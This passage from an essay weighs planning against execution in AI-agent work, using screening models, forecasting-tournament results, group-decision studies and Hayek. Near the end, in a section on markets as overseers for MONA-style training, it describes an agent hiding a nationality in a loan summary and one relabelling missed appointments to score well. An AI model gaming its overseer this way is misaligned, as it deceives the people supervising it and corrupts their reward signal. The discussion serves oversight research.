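At the website, planning becomes the main limit, but a bad plan wastes far fewer days than it used to. People who say planning will matter more and people who say it will matter less can therefore both be right, since the first group means its share of the delay and the second means the number of days lost. At the clinics, the distinction hardly matters, because a bad plan still wastes almost as many days as before.

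Trial and error can replace good judgment only if the trials measure the real aim. The history of drug discovery shows why cheap trials may not help much otherwise. Companies made it very cheap to test a molecule against a protein, but they needed to know whether the molecule would help patients.

AI could also speed up the testing or improve the choice. An accurate simulation of the clinics' patients would cut T, and an adviser with better judgment than the lead would raise q. If such advisers become available, insisting on human planners will do the most harm in planning-bound work. But much of that work is slow to show results, so companies will have the least evidence there about whether to trust the AI's choices.

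### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher would have to improve planning and execution separately to find out which one limits the results. Counting pull requests or hours of agent work can't show this, because both can rise even when every plan is wrong.

A group of companies with similar products could run such an experiment. Some teams would build features that their own planners chose, and others would build features that had already worked in controlled tests at another company in the group. Within each set, half the teams would use older agents and half would use newer ones. All teams could test their features and drop the failures. After a year, the researchers would count the improvements that controlled tests had confirmed, perhaps with results like these invented ones:

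| | Older agents | Newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Features the planners chose | 10 | 12 |
| Features that had worked elsewhere | 25 | 40 |

Planning is the bottleneck here. With the older agents, better choices add 15 improvements, while switching to the newer agents adds only two if the planners' own choices are kept. With the newer agents, better choices add 28. If easier trial and error were making planning matter less, better choices would add fewer improvements with the newer agents than with the older ones, because the planners' teams could try enough ideas to catch up. The experiment would probably understate what perfect planning could achieve, because a feature that worked at one company may fail at another.

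In AI research, Kirgis and colleagues could extend their test. One agent would again receive only the research question, and a second would also receive the original paper's plan, without its results. Each agent would write a paper, and human researchers would write a third by carrying out the first agent's plan. Reviewers would judge all three without knowing who planned or carried out the work. If they accept only the paper based on the original plan, planning is what holds the agents back. If the second agent fails even with that plan, its execution isn't yet as good as the engineering suggests.

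## Whether institutions plan better than individuals

So far the planner has mostly been one person, the team lead. But companies and governments rarely leave a large plan to one person. If an organisation can arrange its people to catch one another's mistakes, its judgment could be much better than the lead's, which would raise the limit on what its AI workers can achieve.

### One signature or two

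*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models an organisation that screens proposed projects. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and tells colleagues only "yes" or "no". In a *hierarchy* of two, both reviewers must approve a project, so the approval rates are p₁² for good projects and p₂² for bad ones. In a *polyarchy* of two, either reviewer can approve a project alone, so the rates are p₁(2 − p₁) and p₂(2 − p₂). A committee approves a project if enough of its members vote for it.

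Suppose each reviewer at the software company approves a good plan with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Half the plans are good. A good plan earns a point, and a bad one loses a point.

| Who has to approve | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Points per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 25 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 27.5 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 22.5 |
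| A majority of three | 90% | 22% | 34 |

Perfect screening would earn 50 points.

The rules for two reviewers give different results only when the reviewers disagree. If a is the share of good plans, x₁ the gain from a good plan and x₂ the loss from a bad one, requiring both signatures is better when

a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂).

In the example, this holds unless a good plan gains at least 1.31 times what a bad one loses. The company should therefore let either reviewer approve a cheap trial that it can easily undo, and require both to approve a change that could drive patients away. In a polyarchy, Greg Linden could have taken his shopping-cart recommendations to another Amazon executive after the first refused.

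Organisations can also combine the two rules. If two pairs of reviewers consider each plan, and the company goes ahead when both members of at least one pair approve, it accepts 87 percent of good plans and 17 percent of bad ones, which beats a single reviewer on both counts. If a group of four, arranged the same way, replaces each reviewer, the 16 people accept 94 percent of good plans and 6 percent of bad ones. With 64 people, the figures are 99 percent and less than 1 percent. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that only cost prevents an organisation from adding enough levels to screen perfectly, however fallible its reviewers are, provided their decisions are better than random.

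This seriously challenges the view that one planner's judgment must limit the system. But somebody still has to propose the good plans, and each reviewer needs at least a slight ability to tell them from bad ones. If nobody can tell whether the unexplained double-booking pattern is good, p₁ equals p₂, and every arrangement accepts it at the same rate whether it is good or bad.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

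The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that with probability c they all give the same verdict, perhaps because they ask the same AI model and repeat its answer, and that they otherwise judge separately. If the shared verdict is only as accurate as one reviewer's, the points per 100 plans fall as follows:

| Probability of a shared verdict, c | Majority of three | Arrangement of 64 |
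|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 29.5 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 27 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 |

At c = 0.8, 64 people do worse than three independent people. Copying the model could still be worthwhile if it is very accurate, but the reviewers would then add nothing.

Asking models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging three equally good models reduces the variance of the error by 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for independent forecasters.

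The correlation probably overstates how far the models share blind spots. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen adds to every model's error. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and still finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A company that keeps upgrading its panel of AI reviewers may get reviewers that are individually better but less able to correct one another.

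An organisation can review the plan for a large project many times and still get it wrong. Railways, dams and computer systems often cost far more than their planners forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has studied such projects for decades, blames both optimism and promoters who understate costs to win approval. If every reviewer works from the promoter's figures, extra reviews repeat the same error.

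Choosing between projects can cause overruns even when all the estimates are honest. Suppose ten projects would each cost £100 million, and the estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of £20 million. The lowest estimate will be about £69 million, so an organisation that picks that project will overspend by about 45 percent. Averaging four estimates for each project would cut the overrun to about 18 percent if the estimates were independent, but would not reduce it if they were all based on the same figures.

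### What forecasting teams achieved

The best evidence for groups comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The researchers randomly assigned most of them to work alone or in teams that shared information and criticised one another's reasoning.

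The *Brier score* adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, while answering "50 percent" to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are average scores from the second year, by when people made the forecast:

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
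| In an elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The first column matters most to a planner, who has to choose before much evidence arrives. In that column, people working alone did only slightly better than someone would by always answering "50 percent" on yes-or-no questions.

The elite teams contained the top 2 percent of the previous year's forecasters. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average, so their earlier success was not just luck. But because the researchers selected them for skill, we can't tell how much they gained from working together. The ordinary teams received extra training in how to work as a group, which may explain part of their advantage. A separate 45-minute course in probability also improved accuracy. Among other things, it taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, which is a sensible precaution against overruns.

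Later work compared teams with *prediction markets*, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30 percent. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of people's forecasts. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. The advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

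Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, found that small elite crowds beat ordinary crowds three times their size in markets and in teams. The two systems were about equally accurate, so who took part mattered more than which system they used. Finding the elite forecasters had taken thousands of participants, hundreds of questions and several years. A company that tries four plans a year would have too few results to identify its best forecasters, but it could ask its staff hundreds of smaller questions about sales, delays and customer complaints.

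These results are more encouraging than those of the experiments in which experts judged research ideas. But the forecasters only predicted events, on questions that stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas the lead needs to know what would happen under each of several plans, sometimes years ahead.

### Facts that only one member knows

Groups do much worse when one member has the decisive fact and doesn't mention it. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person therefore knows two facts for guilt and one for innocence and votes "guilty", although together they know three facts for innocence and only two for guilt. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*.

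When the facts that favor the best option are split among a group's members, which is called a hidden profile, no way of combining yes-or-no votes can find that option, because every vote is wrong. The members have to share their facts, and they usually don't. Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Quality of group decisions by board members* points out that groups tend to stay with the option most members preferred before they talked.

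Researchers design these tasks to make groups fail, so ordinary committees probably do less badly. But the waiting list at the clinics fits the pattern well, because everyone on the product committee knows the arguments for reminders and only the agent writing tests has seen the list.

Two recent trials used a language model to run the discussion. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. The facts each person received favoured the second-best city. In some groups, GPT-4o drew out quiet members and kept track of the arguments. These groups mentioned about three more facts than the unaided groups, but 23 percent of the aided groups chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of the unaided groups, a difference that chance could explain.

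The groups' bigger problem was weighing what they had heard. If they had counted the good and bad points that came up in their own discussions, 63 percent of the groups with GPT-4o and 60 percent of the unaided groups would have chosen the best city. A plain tally would have been an easy improvement, though people may reasonably think some points matter more than others.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report that, among 138 groups of three choosing a job candidate, those helped by GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best. After each message, it decided whether to summarise, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6 percent of those without it.

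This task was easier, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate rather than to the same wrong one. A group also counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the model's help made unanimity much more likely, so some of the improvement may have come from persuading the last member to agree. When the model wrote to everyone together, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without help. When it wrote to members privately, they revealed 1.9, not significantly more than without help, but the groups' accuracy rose just as much.

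Both trials used strangers in short text chats. Córdova and colleagues cite a field experiment closer to company planning, in which professionals from one firm developed product ideas. Individuals with AI did about as well as teams without it, but adding AI to a team made no significant difference. For work like this, a lead who has a good AI system may gain little from also using a committee.

### Whether AI workers can supply local knowledge

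In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because much of the knowledge they need is scattered among many people. This knowledge is about particular places and times, such as which machine is idle this week, and it changes before anyone can compile it. He proposed letting the people who have it decide, relying on prices for what they need to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users buy less without having to learn why.

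AI workers weaken part of this argument. They can write long reports at almost no cost, and other AI systems can read all of them. An agent could also interview every receptionist each week, which the lead has no time to do. In both facilitation trials the model had no information about the options, whereas the agent in the booking module has read the waiting list and doesn't need a human colleague to mention it.

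But someone then has to decide which reports matter. Suppose forty agents each report five unexpected things a day, and two of the 200 reports are important. An AI reviewer with the error rates used above would pass on 61 reports, nearly all of them unimportant. If two independent reviewers must both approve a report, the lead has only 19 to read, but she misses 36 percent of the important ones. Her company can improve the filter by telling the reviewers more about its aims, but this may reveal more of the plan to systems it may not fully trust.

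Some local knowledge would also never reach a report. A receptionist may handle nervous patients well without being able to explain how, and she may not think a habit worth mentioning until a new plan disrupts it. Hayek would let the clinic change the plan. If an AI worker can change it instead, the company gives up some human planning to benefit from local knowledge.

### Markets and research teams as overseers

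A company could also use an institution to train its workers. Farquhar and colleagues list relying on a prediction market or a research team as one way to set approval for MONA.

They warn that in the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in the agent's summary and correctly predict that the agent would score well. The price would rise, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the agent for cheating. None of the traders would have lied, because their task was only to predict the score.

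She could ask about more than one result. At the clinics, a market on recorded missed appointments would reward an agent that relabelled them as cancellations, but a second market on how many patients turned up would not. This works only for side effects she thinks to ask about.

Teams that explain their forecasts may be safer than markets. A trader who spots a trick can profit by keeping it quiet, whereas the forecasting teams shared their reasons, and members who commented more were somewhat more accurate. Markets and teams were about equally accurate in the tournament, so an overseer would probably lose little accuracy by choosing a team. She would still have to judge the team's explanation, because the team could also hide something from her or fail to understand the trick.

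### Weeks of deliberation and hours of work

Good institutions are slow. Sah and Stiglitz left time out of their model but noted that every extra level of review delays the decision. An AI agent that finishes a subgoal in two hours may have to wait until a committee's next meeting.

The earlier formula for how long a company waits for a plan that works shows when the delay is worthwhile. If deliberation takes D days for each plan, the wait becomes

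(D + B + T)/q,

where B is the building time, T the testing time and q the chance that a plan works. Suppose deliberation raises q from one third to one half. It then shortens the wait only if D is less than half of B + T:

| | Agents that build in 20 days | Agents that build in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Large website, 10-day test | Up to 15 days of deliberation | Up to 6 days |
| Clinics, 80-day test | Up to 50 days | Up to 41 days |

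Long deliberation is much harder to justify at the website when workers are faster, and the team there may do better to try the plan. At the clinics, a committee can still meet for several weeks and save time overall. The formula counts only days, so plans that could do lasting harm may deserve longer deliberation than it would justify.

Slow approval is less of a problem in training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that markets, tournaments and entire research projects could rate an agent's steps in advance. The agent could then work at full speed using what it had learned from the ratings. But it would still meet situations the institution had never considered, and it might guess wrongly about what the institution would approve.

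### A test of organisations against their best member

An experiment on a large website could show whether organisations choose better plans than individuals. Coding agents would build 200 proposed changes, and the site would test each one on randomly chosen visitors. Before seeing any results, sixty reviewers would each judge every proposal independently. Researchers could then use their verdicts to calculate what any hierarchy, polyarchy or committee would have approved. Other reviewers would work in discussion teams or trade in a market. Within each arrangement, some groups would use no AI, some would share one model, and some would have a different model for each person.

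The researchers should compare each organisation with its best member as well as its average one. To avoid rewarding luck, they could pick the best member using the first hundred proposals and make the comparison on the second hundred. If the organisations did no better than that person, the relevant limit would be one person's judgment, and the company should focus on finding the right person. If only the groups without a shared model did better, independence would matter more than the organisation's structure.

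To test Hayek's argument, the researchers could also hide something useful in the code of half the projects, as the waiting list was hidden from the lead, and count how often it changed the decision. If the agents found it but the committee never heard about it, the company would need better reporting. If the committee heard about it and still chose the reminders, the company would instead need a better way to weigh the facts it already had.
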